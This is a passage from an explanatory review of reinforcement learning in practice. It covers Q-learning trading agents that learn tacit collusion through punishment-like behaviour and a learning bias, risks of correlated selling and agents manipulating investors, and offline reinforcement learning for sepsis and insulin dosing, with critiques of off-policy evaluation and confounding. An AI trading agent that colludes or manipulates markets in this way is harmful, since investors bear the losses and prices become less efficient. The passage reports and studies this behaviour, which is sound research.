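The agents in Gufler and colleagues' study saw nothing that depended on past trades, so they couldn't learn to coordinate. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading agents that could see the last price could learn to collude. Colluding here means trading less aggressively so that all the agents earn more than they would by competing, without any agreement or communication.

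Their market extends a well-known 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. Each period has a new asset, such as an option that is about to expire, with an average value of 1. A period goes as follows:

1. Each speculator (there are two in the basic version) learns the asset's true value v and places an order x.
2. Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to v, add a random order with a standard deviation of σ.
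3. A market maker sees only the total order and sets the price p.
4. Investors who ignore news about v buy if the price is below 1 and sell if it is above. The strength of their response is ξ.
5. Each speculator earns (v − p) · x.

The market maker tries to avoid both pricing errors and a large inventory. In the main experiments, ξ is 500, inventory matters most, and each unit ordered raises the price by about 0.002.

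The speculators use ordinary Q-learning with a table, so this is not deep reinforcement learning. The state consists of the last price, the last value and the current value. With 31 price levels, 10 values and 15 order sizes, each table has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries. The learning rate is 0.01, the discount factor is 0.95, and exploration gradually falls to zero. Each experiment consists of 1,000 runs, and each run continues until no speculator's strategy has changed for a million periods.

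### How much collusion is worth

Suppose the asset is worth 2, which is 1 above the average, and ignore the noise traders. Using the price response of 0.002, the speculators' profits are:

| | Orders | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 and 167 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 125 and 125 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Only the second holds back | 187.5 and 125 | 70.3 | 46.9 |

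Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards that of a perfect cartel:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

With little noise (σ = 0.1), Δ averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level. The two figures are consistent because even a perfect cartel would earn only 12.5 per cent above that level in this market.

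Each speculator earned about 54 per period at the expense of the investors who ignore news. Those investors lost about 108 per period, compared with about 98 if the speculators had competed. Collusion also made the market less liquid and left prices further from the asset's true value.

### Punishment after a price move

The outcome in the second row of the table looks hard to sustain, because a speculator who stops holding back immediately gains 7.8. Human cartels deter this by threatening to retaliate. If the rival responds by competing for two periods, the deviator loses 6.9 in each, or 12.9 in total after discounting, so deviating is unprofitable. One period of retaliation would cost the deviator only 6.6 after discounting, which is less than the initial gain.

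A Q-table contains no concept of a threat. Dou and colleagues explain how the speculators arrive at the same behaviour:

1. At first all orders are mostly random. Large orders do well against random opponents, so they receive high estimated values.
2. As exploration fades, both speculators place large orders. Prices now move strongly with the asset's value, profits shrink, and the estimated values of large orders fall.
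3. Eventually small orders have the higher estimates in states where the last price moved only moderately. When both speculators place small orders, the next price also moves moderately, which brings back the same kind of state and reinforces the habit.
4. After a strong price move, large orders still have the highest estimates. Both speculators therefore switch to them for a while, and this acts as the punishment.

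To check this, the researchers added an unexpected order after training. An order of 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual size had no effect on later trading. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent set off similar bursts of large orders in the next period and weaker ones in the period after. A fixed threshold would produce this pattern, and a fairly small random order can push both speculators across such a threshold together.

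In the most convincing test, removing the last price from the state reduced collusion to zero, even though nothing else about the market had changed.

This route works only if prices reveal what the other speculator did. In the example, the deviator's extra 62.5 units move the price by 0.125. Random orders typically move it by 0.0002 when σ is 0.1, but by 0.2 when σ is 100, which is enough to hide the deviation.

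### Bad luck that the agents never correct

When the noise level σ was 100, the speculators no longer reacted to unexpected orders. They didn't react even when the researchers forced one of them to trade more aggressively, yet their profits were still well above the competitive level. Collusion was weakest at intermediate levels of noise and strengthened again as noise increased further.

Dou and colleagues trace this to a bias in the learning itself, which corrects overestimates but not underestimates. In an invented example, an aggressive order earns 110 or loses 90 with equal chance, for an average profit of 10. A cautious order always earns 8. An agent starts with the correct estimates, has a learning rate of 0.1 and considers only immediate profit. If the first aggressive order loses, its estimate for aggressive orders falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. The agent switches to cautious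 orders and, once exploration has ended, never finds out that the estimate is wrong. If the first aggressive order wins, the estimate rises to 20, but the agent keeps placing aggressive orders and later losses bring the estimate back down.

This bias is greatest for large orders because noise changes their profit more. When random orders move the price by 0.2, profit changes by about 33 on an order of 167 and 25 on an order of 125. Both speculators end up avoiding large orders, and both earn more as a result. Either could gain by trading more, but the profit estimates in its table are lower for larger orders.

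Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial stupidity" and the punishment route "artificial intelligence". The bias also produced collusion when few investors ignored the news (ξ = 5), however much noise there was. A higher discount factor strengthened the punishment route but had little effect on the bias. Adding speculators, up to nine, generally weakened both routes. Limiting trading agents' memory might prevent punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make the bias worse.

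### Is it collusion, and would it happen in a real market?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement. Dou and colleagues instead define it by results: profits are above the competitive level, and each speculator could gain in the short term by deviating at the other's expense. They accept that the learning bias may not count as collusion under the stricter definition of Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that Q-learning agents could learn to keep shop prices high by punishing price cuts. The distinction matters in law because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent, which neither route involves.

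The apparent punishment may not even cause the high profits. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) discusses research in which agents that explored at the same time and adjusted slowly produced both high prices and patterns that look like retaliation, without one causing the other. This explanation fits the low-noise experiments of Dou and colleagues poorly, because removing the last price ended the collusion there. For the high-noise experiments, it is fairly similar to their own explanation.

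Training length is a bigger problem. The runs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, or about three to 8,500 years at one period per second during US trading hours. In a workshop discussion with the same title as the paper, Yang (2025) described the paper's question as how the algorithms behave once learning has stabilised. An agent that learned only from live trading might never reach that point before the market changed. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train agents in simulated markets, where many periods can be run quickly. But the speculators learned to collude by adapting to each other, and rival firms train their agents separately. For their agents to learn to collude this way, each firm's simulator would have to include a learner that behaves much like the rival's.

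Dou and colleagues also report collusion across a broad range of learning rates and exploration speeds, with speculators that learn at different rates, and with a market maker that uses Q-learning itself. These variations partly address the objection that the speculators are too alike, although they all still use Q-learning.

### Tests with neural networks

Neural networks could shorten the training, since a network doesn't have to learn every table entry separately. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of simulated price competition, describes an experiment in which a deep Q-network learned to collude faster than a table but ended with lower profits. In other pricing simulations, PPO and deep Q-networks generally came close to competitive prices, and pairing different methods made high prices less likely. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) uses a version of SAC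 because Q-tables learn slowly.

There are fewer tests in financial markets. In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong trained competing market makers with deep reinforcement learning. The gap between their buying and selling prices settled above the competitive level, which makes trading more expensive for everyone else. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) links above-competitive results in order execution to the agents' memory. Dou and colleagues similarly found that a longer history of prices and orders strengthened punishment.

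So collusion doesn't require tabular learning, but it seems to depend heavily on the algorithm and on what the agents observe. These design choices can affect a whole market. A developer who adds the last price to the state may only want a better forecast, but could turn competing agents into colluding ones.

### Correlated selling and crashes

Collusion is a different danger from many agents selling at once. Colluding speculators profit by trading less than competitors would, whereas agents that all sell together usually lose money and need not react to one another.

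*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market of naive traders can produce sensible prices if their errors are independent, but learning agents that share data or an underlying model may make the same errors. Suppose 20 funds each sell on 5 per cent of days. If they decide independently, ten or more sell on the same day about once in 90 million days. If they all run copies of one policy on the same data, all 20 sell together on one day in 20.

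Variation between training runs is a nuisance for a single developer, but it could offer some protection in a market with many learning traders, because policies trained with different seeds may sell at different times. However, the FinRL Bitcoin agents made identical trades, which suggests that this protection may be weak.

Correlated selling becomes a crash if falling prices trigger more sales. If each fall of 1 per cent causes sales that lower the price by another 0.5 per cent, an initial fall of 1 per cent grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 per cent. If each fall of 1 per cent causes a further fall of 0.9 per cent, the total is 10 per cent. If the further fall is 1 per cent or more, the price keeps falling until other buyers step in or the exchange halts trading.

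Dou and colleagues' market can't show such a spiral because each asset lasts only one period. Newer work by Dou and Goldstein comes closer to showing one. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

### Warnings from central banks and regulators

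The Bank of England has been the most specific. In a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026, it rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations focused on herding.

Deputy governor Sarah Breeden returned to the subject in June, in the speech *Agents of change* (2026). She warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded to similar signals in the same way, as Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reported. The Bank was studying this with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, and considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches. According to Banking Exchange, Breeden also thought it unrealistic to have a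 person approve every action an agent takes. Her view suggests that the existing duties on firms that trade by algorithm may not be enough.

In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee named collusion as another danger, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. In its assessment that month, the committee considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

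These warnings concern what agents could do. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech that most current uses involve limited autonomy, but that agents are beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies (*Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Much of this debate is about generative AI and agents built on language models, so the growing number of agents in finance is weak evidence of how many traders use deep reinforcement learning.

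Financial authorities have also warned about AI risks that do not require a trading agent that learns. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that the US brokerage regulator FINRA, the international Financial Stability Board and Canada's banking supervisor each described AI as a threat to financial stability. They cited high share valuations, borrowing by retail investors and cyberattacks.

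Real-world evidence on learning algorithms is limited. Dou and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning. The closest evidence of collusion comes from petrol stations. *Convergence to collusion* cites studies of the German market in which profit margins rose gradually over a couple of years after stations adopted pricing algorithms. That is far less time than many of the simulated speculators needed, but petrol stations can see each other's prices, while a trader on an anonymous exchange has to infer what its rivals did.

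## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

The best-known attempts to learn a treatment by reinforcement learning concern sepsis, although the medical papers that robustness researchers cite are about suturing videos and radiotherapy. In sepsis, the body's abnormal reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it affected about 250,000 people a year in the UK, of whom 48,000 died, according to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the registration of a hospital study. Researchers in this field train programs on hospitals' detailed records of past cases, a method called offline reinforcement learning, because nobody would let an untrained program try out doses on critically ill patients.

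### Fluids and vasopressors

Septic patients often have dangerously low blood pressure. To raise it, doctors can give intravenous fluid, which adds volume to the bloodstream, or vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can harm the heart and circulation. Doctors adjust both treatments over several days, and each dose affects which later doses are safe, so the problem suits reinforcement learning.

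Nobody knows the best balance between the two. Recent trials did not settle whether to give fluid freely or sparingly in the early hours, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. A learning program might therefore improve on current practice.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They divided the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables such as blood pressure, laboratory results and the treatment given. The k-means clustering algorithm sorted these steps into 750 groups of similar patients, which served as the states. Fluid and vasopressors each had five dose levels, including none, so there were 25 possible actions.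 The reward came only at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The researchers then counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. The AI Clinician stores all its values in a table of 750 states by 25 actions. It therefore uses reinforcement learning but not deep reinforcement learning, and its weaknesses cannot come from a neural network.

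The researchers tested the AI Clinician on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units in the US. Doctors gave these patients vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, whereas the AI Clinician would have done so 30 per cent of the time and favoured less fluid. Its policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Ignoring the discount factor, a value of V corresponds to a death rate of (100 − V)/200, so these estimates imply that deaths would fall from about 22 to 8 per cent. Komorowski and colleagues point out that every attempt in the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with a new treatment had failed. It would be very surprising if better doses of two old treatments prevented almost two thirds of deaths, so the method behind the estimate needs careful examination.

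The policy was also the best of 500, each based on a different clustering of the Boston data. Testing it on records from other hospitals removes most of the effect of luck in that selection, but not the effect of any errors that both sets of records share.

The clustering was a source of instability, because k-means starts from random points and can group the same patients differently each time. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, ran a simplified version with 100 clusters five times. The last four policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14 per cent. So policies can vary severely between runs even without a deep network. Clusters also have sharp boundaries, so a patient close to one might get a different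 dose after a trivial change in a laboratory value.

### Deep Q-networks for the same decision

A neural network can use the measurements directly, without clusters. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, by Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), proposed deep reinforcement learning for sepsis a year before the AI Clinician article. Others added networks that summarise a patient's history. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) describes AI Clinician II, a successor with a recurrent network. Its estimated value was higher than that of the doctors and the original AI Clinician under all three estimation methods.

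In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) examined how much such a policy depends on choices that a developer could reasonably make either way. They used a dueling double deep Q-network. "Double" means that one network picks the best next action and another estimates its value, which reduces the overestimation caused by taking a maximum. "Dueling" means that the network separately estimates how well the patient is doing and how much each treatment would add.

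The data covered the first 72 hours in intensive care of 7,956 patients, and the policy again chose among 25 actions. In the standard version, each step lasted one hour, and an encoder network called an LSTM summarised the patient's history, including earlier doses. The reward depended on the patient's risk of dying within 30 days, as predicted by another network:

reward = ln(odds of death before the step) − ln(odds of death after it)

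If the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.11 and the reward is 0.81.

Lu and colleagues changed these choices and compared how often the resulting policies recommended each action.

| Change | Effect on the recommended treatment |
|---|---|
| Earlier doses left out | Average vasopressor doses 1.6 to 1.8 times as high, fluid doses 1.7 to 3.1 times as high |
| Steps of four hours instead of one | Vasopressors 40 per cent more often, fluid alone 34 per cent less often |
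| Reward for long-term survival and final condition | More high fluid doses; in one version, the maximum dose 40 per cent of the time |
| A GRU encoder instead of an LSTM | Fluid much more often |
| Another random seed | Very different vasopressor use, with similar estimated values |

Only the first result has a clear explanation. Patients who have already had large doses tend to do worse, and doctors are then less likely to give them more. If the network isn't given the earlier doses, it associates withholding treatment with poor outcomes and overestimates the benefit of treatment. The network trained without this history recommended vasopressors at every step, which would be harmful. Three earlier deep Q-network studies of sepsis had also left the history out.

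The choice of encoder is more worrying because there is no medical reason to prefer either one. It also changed the effect of other choices. Four-hour steps led to more high vasopressor doses with the LSTM but more high fluid doses with the GRU.

Policies trained with different random seeds had similar estimated values but would have treated patients differently, so a developer could not use the estimates to choose between them. The variation was larger with long-term rewards.

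Part of each difference in these comparisons may be seed variation, because for each setting except the seed test, Lu and colleagues trained five policies and kept the one with the highest estimated value. The comparisons may also understate how much the policies disagree, because they use totals over all patients, and two policies with the same totals could still treat different patients.

The policies also differed suspiciously from doctors. For patients with mild organ failure, they were five to seven times as likely to recommend vasopressors as doctors were to give them. For the sickest patients, they rarely recommended the maximum dose of both treatments, which doctors often gave. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for situations in which policies from many settings agree, then having medical experts and epidemiologists examine only those recommendations.

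### Estimating a policy's value from other people's decisions

Lu and colleagues compared doses because they didn't trust the usual estimates of value. The standard approach to off-policy evaluation is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. A patient's weight is

w = product over all steps of [ π(a | s) / b(a | s) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses the recorded action and b(a | s) is the probability that doctors choose it. The estimated value is then the weighted average of the patients' rewards.

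Suppose the policy recommends a single dose at each step, and doctors choose that dose a quarter of the time. A patient's weight falls to zero if the doctors chose a different dose even once, so a patient whose doctors matched the policy at four steps in a row has a weight of 4⁴ = 256 to represent the many who didn't match.

Now suppose only three patients in the test data have a weight above zero. One matched for four steps, and the other two stayed for a single step, so the weights are 256, 4 and 4. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted patients would be as informative:

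(256 + 4 + 4)² / (256² + 4² + 4²) ≈ 1.06

The estimate depends almost entirely on one patient. It is +94 if that patient survived and the other two died, and −94 if that patient died and the other two survived.

Real data are not much better. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test set, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay offers fewer chances for the doctors' actions to differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the full treatment of only 167 patients. The problem also occurs outside sepsis. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, the effective sample size was 94 out of 44,894 patients, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

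Such estimates can also be biased. Under one method that Gottesman and colleagues tested, the policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored highest. That estimate counted only patients who had received neither, and they were less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) similarly objects that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients would look good, because doctors almost never do this and so the patients who died get almost no weight. The 2021 study therefore omitted off-policy evaluation.

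The developer has to estimate the probability that doctors would choose each treatment, and errors in these estimates multiply across steps. If the true probability is 0.25 at each of four steps but the developer estimates 0.20, the weight is 625 instead of 256.

Developers can make the estimates less noisy in several ways. Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened policy that follows the AI Clinician's advice 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picks another dose, so a mismatch makes the weight small but not zero. Other methods cap the weights or combine them with a model that predicts rewards, which reduces the noise but adds the model's errors. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, one such model predicted no deaths under the learned policy.

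The length of a time step affects the evaluation as well as the policy. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays, then tested each policy on data at every step length. In their main set-up, which had roughly 2,750 test patients, the effective sample size was between 26 and 50 with one-hour test data and between 306 and 341 with eight-hour data. The effective sample size is smaller with shorter steps because there are more decisions, and so more chances for the policy to differ from the doctors.

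Sun and Tang found that policies with one- or two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results, which supports Lu and colleagues' doubts about the usual four hours. But this held only when they modelled the doctors' behaviour by looking up similar patients, and the pattern changed when they used a neural network for that model during training. The gains were also small. Actual survival was about 94 per cent, and estimated survival under most policies was between 91 and 97 per cent. The candidate policies with estimates close to 100 per cent had the smallest effective sample sizes, so a developer who picked the policy with the highest estimate would mostly be selecting on noise.

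### Why treatment can look harmful

More patients would make these estimates less noisy, but not necessarily correct. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. If the records don't show everything the doctors knew, the treatment looks more harmful than it is, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Suppose 100 patients are severely ill and 100 mildly ill, and a drug lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in both groups. Doctors give it to 80 of the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones.

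| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 10 of 20 die (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 10 dies (10%) | 18 of 90 die (20%) |
| All | 33 of 90 die (37%) | 28 of 110 die (25%) |

A program given information about how ill each patient is will learn that the drug helps, but one given only the bottom row will learn to withhold it. Real records fall somewhere in between, with blood pressure and laboratory results but perhaps not how the patient looked to an experienced nurse. No statistical test can show that the records include every relevant factor, so researchers have to rely on medical knowledge. The problem extends to newer kinds of AI advice. *Precision medicine in sepsis* (Martin-Loeches and Zhang, 2026) warns that models trained on doctors' prescribing may reproduce this confounding instead of estimating what another treatment would have done.

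Confounding also undermines another argument for the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues found that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations and rose as the difference grew. On a graph, this forms a U with its lowest point where the actual and recommended doses match. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for two obviously bad policies, random doses and no treatment, and again got a U. For the no-treatment policy, the difference is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive more. A U-shaped graph is therefore almost no evidence that a policy is good.

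### Treatments that few patients received

Another error arises when doctors rarely tried an action. Suppose 1,000 very sick patients received vasopressors and half died, for an average reward of 0. Two similar patients received none and both survived, perhaps because they were already recovering, for an average of +100. The greedy policy would then withhold vasopressors from the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues saw this tendency in the policies they trained, and it may explain why Lu and colleagues' networks gave the sickest patients so little.

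An agent that could experiment would soon correct this error. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, explains that an offline agent cannot, and that bootstrapping then spreads the error to other states. Because the AI Clinician used a table, its developers had a simple safeguard: they could count how often each transition occurred and ignore the rare ones. A deep network has no such counts and gives every action a value, including actions that no doctor has taken in a similar case.

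Conservative offline learning tries to prevent this. In batch-constrained Q-learning, which Sun and Tang used, the policy may choose only actions that doctors take with at least a certain probability in that state. Conservative Q-learning instead adds a penalty to the network's training error:

α · [ ln(sum over all actions a of e^Q(s, a)) − Q(s, recorded action) ]

The factor α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the network gives the recorded action a value of 1 and the only other action a value of 3. With α = 1, the penalty is ln(e¹ + e³) − 1 = 2.1. If the network lowers the second value to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.5. Training therefore pushes down the values of unrecorded actions unless there is good evidence for them.

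These methods address overestimation but not confounding. In the example with 200 patients, doctors gave the drug 90 times and withheld it 110 times, so both actions are well represented and the penalty barely affects the comparison. A conservative policy trained without data on how ill the patients were would still withhold a useful drug. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues more generally that conservative algorithms can't recover causal effects that the data don't identify.

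The evaluation of a conservative policy may also be unreliable. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied conservative Q-learning to steroid doses in 3,070 patients. It used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a second network to predict a policy's total reward, and estimated 1.94 for the learned policy and 1.84 for the doctors. But survival added 1 to the reward and death subtracted 1, and 39 per cent of the patients died, so the doctors' average from these outcomes was about 0.23. Bonuses for daily improvement could add at most 0.15 a day for seven days, which would bring the doctors' average to about 1.3. The estimate for the doctors is therefore at least 0.5 too high, an error five times the learned policy's claimed advantage of 0.1.

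Wanjari tested another method, which lowers the reward for actions far from any recorded case. Towards the end of a patient's stay, its choices matched the doctors' 86 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the same algorithm without the penalty. This agreement does not show that patients would do better under the policy.

### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add a second one, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in the medical journal JAMA, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for the narrower task of deciding every hour whether to start vasopressin. This larger study, known as OVISS, used the records of 3,608 patients in California for training and 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals for the main test.

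The policy recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of the test patients, while doctors had given it to 31 per cent. It also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37. When doctors' decisions matched the policy's, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

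Kalimouttou and colleagues state that they used existing records for OVISS and didn't test the policy on new patients, although some reviews call the study prospective. OVISS also isn't clear evidence about deep reinforcement learning, because the main article doesn't name the algorithm and one of the methods papers it cites is about reinforcement learning with decision trees.

The researchers checked the result in more ways than most do, and it was sensitive to their design choices. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or with equal weights for all parts of the reward. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, which shortens the planning horizon from about 100 hours to 20, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. Losing significance doesn't mean the effect is zero, but the same kinds of choices changed Lu and colleagues'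 policies. Zhao argues that when small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, researchers have found a problem in how they specified the task and shouldn't simply choose one of the policies.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) question the OVISS reward in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors that uses OVISS as its example. The reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 point for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose. If we ignore discounting and the other parts of the reward, a patient whose dose fell in 21 different hours and who then died would count as a small success. The OVISS researchers tried equal weights as a check, but these make death matter even less. Murray and colleagues would have preferred a check in which nothing could outweigh a death.

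They also point out that the records lacked important confounders, such as whether the patient received the right antibiotics in time. Kalimouttou and colleagues measured how strong such a factor would have to be. For a common outcome, an odds ratio of 0.81 is roughly a risk ratio of √0.81 = 0.90, or 1.11 when inverted. The standard formula then gives

E-value = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

A hidden factor that raised both the chance of following the policy and the chance of survival by 46 per cent could therefore explain the whole result. Prompt antibiotics at a well-run hospital might have nearly that large an effect on both. Two further checks for associations that shouldn't exist found none, which is somewhat reassuring.

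Trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Murray and colleagues consider the OVISS benefit larger than these trials would lead one to expect. That benefit converts to a risk ratio of about 0.90, which is within the trials' interval, so the results don't contradict each other. But the trials are also compatible with no benefit, and they tested the drugs rather than the OVISS rule for when to start vasopressin.

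There is little direct evidence on patients treated exactly as the policy advised. The policy and the doctors both chose vasopressin for 2,362 patients, but doctors started it in the recommended hour in only 14 per cent of those cases. Practice also varied between hospitals. Doctors in California started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14, while those in the Pittsburgh hospitals that supplied most of the test patients waited until 0.6. A policy trained on one group would therefore be used in a different environment in the other.

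### From records to the bedside

Zhao describes the evidence for such systems as a ladder with six rungs:

1. a formulation of the problem that makes clinical sense
2. data that can support the comparison at all
3. an estimate of the policy's value
4. stress tests under other assumptions
5. a prospective study with real users
6. monitoring after introduction

Each rung depends on the ones below it and can't replace them. A high estimated value belongs on the third rung, and it means little if confounding leaves the second rung missing. Lu and colleagues' experiments belong on the fourth rung, and few systems have gone further. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of precision medicine in critical care, reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

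The AI Clinician has come closer to clinical use than most such systems. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examined its behaviour in four defined clinical hazards. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* study, which received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022, was to run the system in two UK hospital groups without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. Off-duty doctors reviewed the recommendations. One aim was to check the system's safety with current British patients. This was a sensible test for environment change because the system had learned from American records from 2001 to 2012.

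In the follow-up study, XP2, the system would run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. According to its registration, the study is planned for 64 participants, including both patients and doctors, and is not yet enrolling. Neither study appears to have published results. XP2 is meant only to show that the system is workable, in preparation for a large randomised trial.

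If the original estimate were right, that trial would need only about 100 patients per group to detect a fall in the death rate from 22 to 8 per cent, by the rule of thumb used earlier for random seeds. Detecting a more believable fall from 20 to 18 per cent would take about 6,400 per group. Martin-Loeches and Zhang describe a recent trial of another personalised approach, which adjusted treatment according to how quickly colour returned to the skin after pressure. Among 1,467 patients, the approach shortened the time on life support but made no significant difference to deaths.

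A doctor would decide whether to follow the policy's advice, which could make an unstable policy less dangerous. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested how well this safeguard works. On the records of 6,928 patients, their AI system's recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions, with one of three types of advice from the system.

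Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3 per cent of decisions. They would have done so in only 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the recommendation. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment in 42.9 per cent. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. This is encouraging, but these figures don't show how physicians would have done without advice.

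Doctors can correct a recommendation only if it seems wrong to them. A maximum dose for a mildly ill patient would stand out. The differences between random seeds in Lu and colleagues' study are harder to notice, because a doctor who sees one plausible vasopressor dose can't know that the same program, trained again with a different seed, would have recommended another.

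## Insulin dosing and dose-finding in cancer trials

Most of the sepsis policies have been tested only on old records, but in diabetes, a deep reinforcement learning system has helped set insulin doses for a small group of hospital patients. Researchers have also trained policies to choose doses in early cancer trials, though only in simulation. Both tasks are easier to check than sepsis treatment, because glucose responds to insulin within hours and statisticians can simulate a dose-finding trial from a few assumptions. But both fields already have simpler methods that work fairly well, so a learned policy has to be enough of an improvement to justify its extra variation.

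### How doctors adjust insulin

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin, and too much glucose stays in the blood. Many patients eventually need insulin injections. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which causes damage over years, while too much causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to a coma within hours. Doctors commonly aim to keep blood glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L).

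One standard rule adjusts long-acting insulin according to the glucose level before breakfast:

| Glucose before breakfast (mmol/L) | Change in dose |
|---|---|
| Below 4.4 | 2 units less |
| 4.4 to 6.0 | None |
| 6.1 to 7.7 | 2 units more |
| 7.8 to 9.9 | 4 units more |
| 10.0 or higher | 6 units more |

Even this rule is sensitive to its input. A reading of 7.7 adds 2 units and a reading of 7.8 adds 4, although no glucose meter can reliably tell the two apart. But a tiny change in the reading can never shift the dose by more than 2 units, and a doctor can see from the table where the jumps are, whereas a neural network guarantees neither.

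### The RL-DITR system

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced RL-DITR, which recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. They developed it from the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai and divided each day into seven steps, from before breakfast to bedtime.

The system has two main parts. A patient model takes the patient's history and a proposed dose, and predicts the next glucose level and reward. A policy proposes the doses, from 1 to 40 units. To plan a day, the policy proposes a dose, the patient model predicts the response, and the policy proposes the next dose from that prediction. The system compares many such plans and keeps the ten best at each step.

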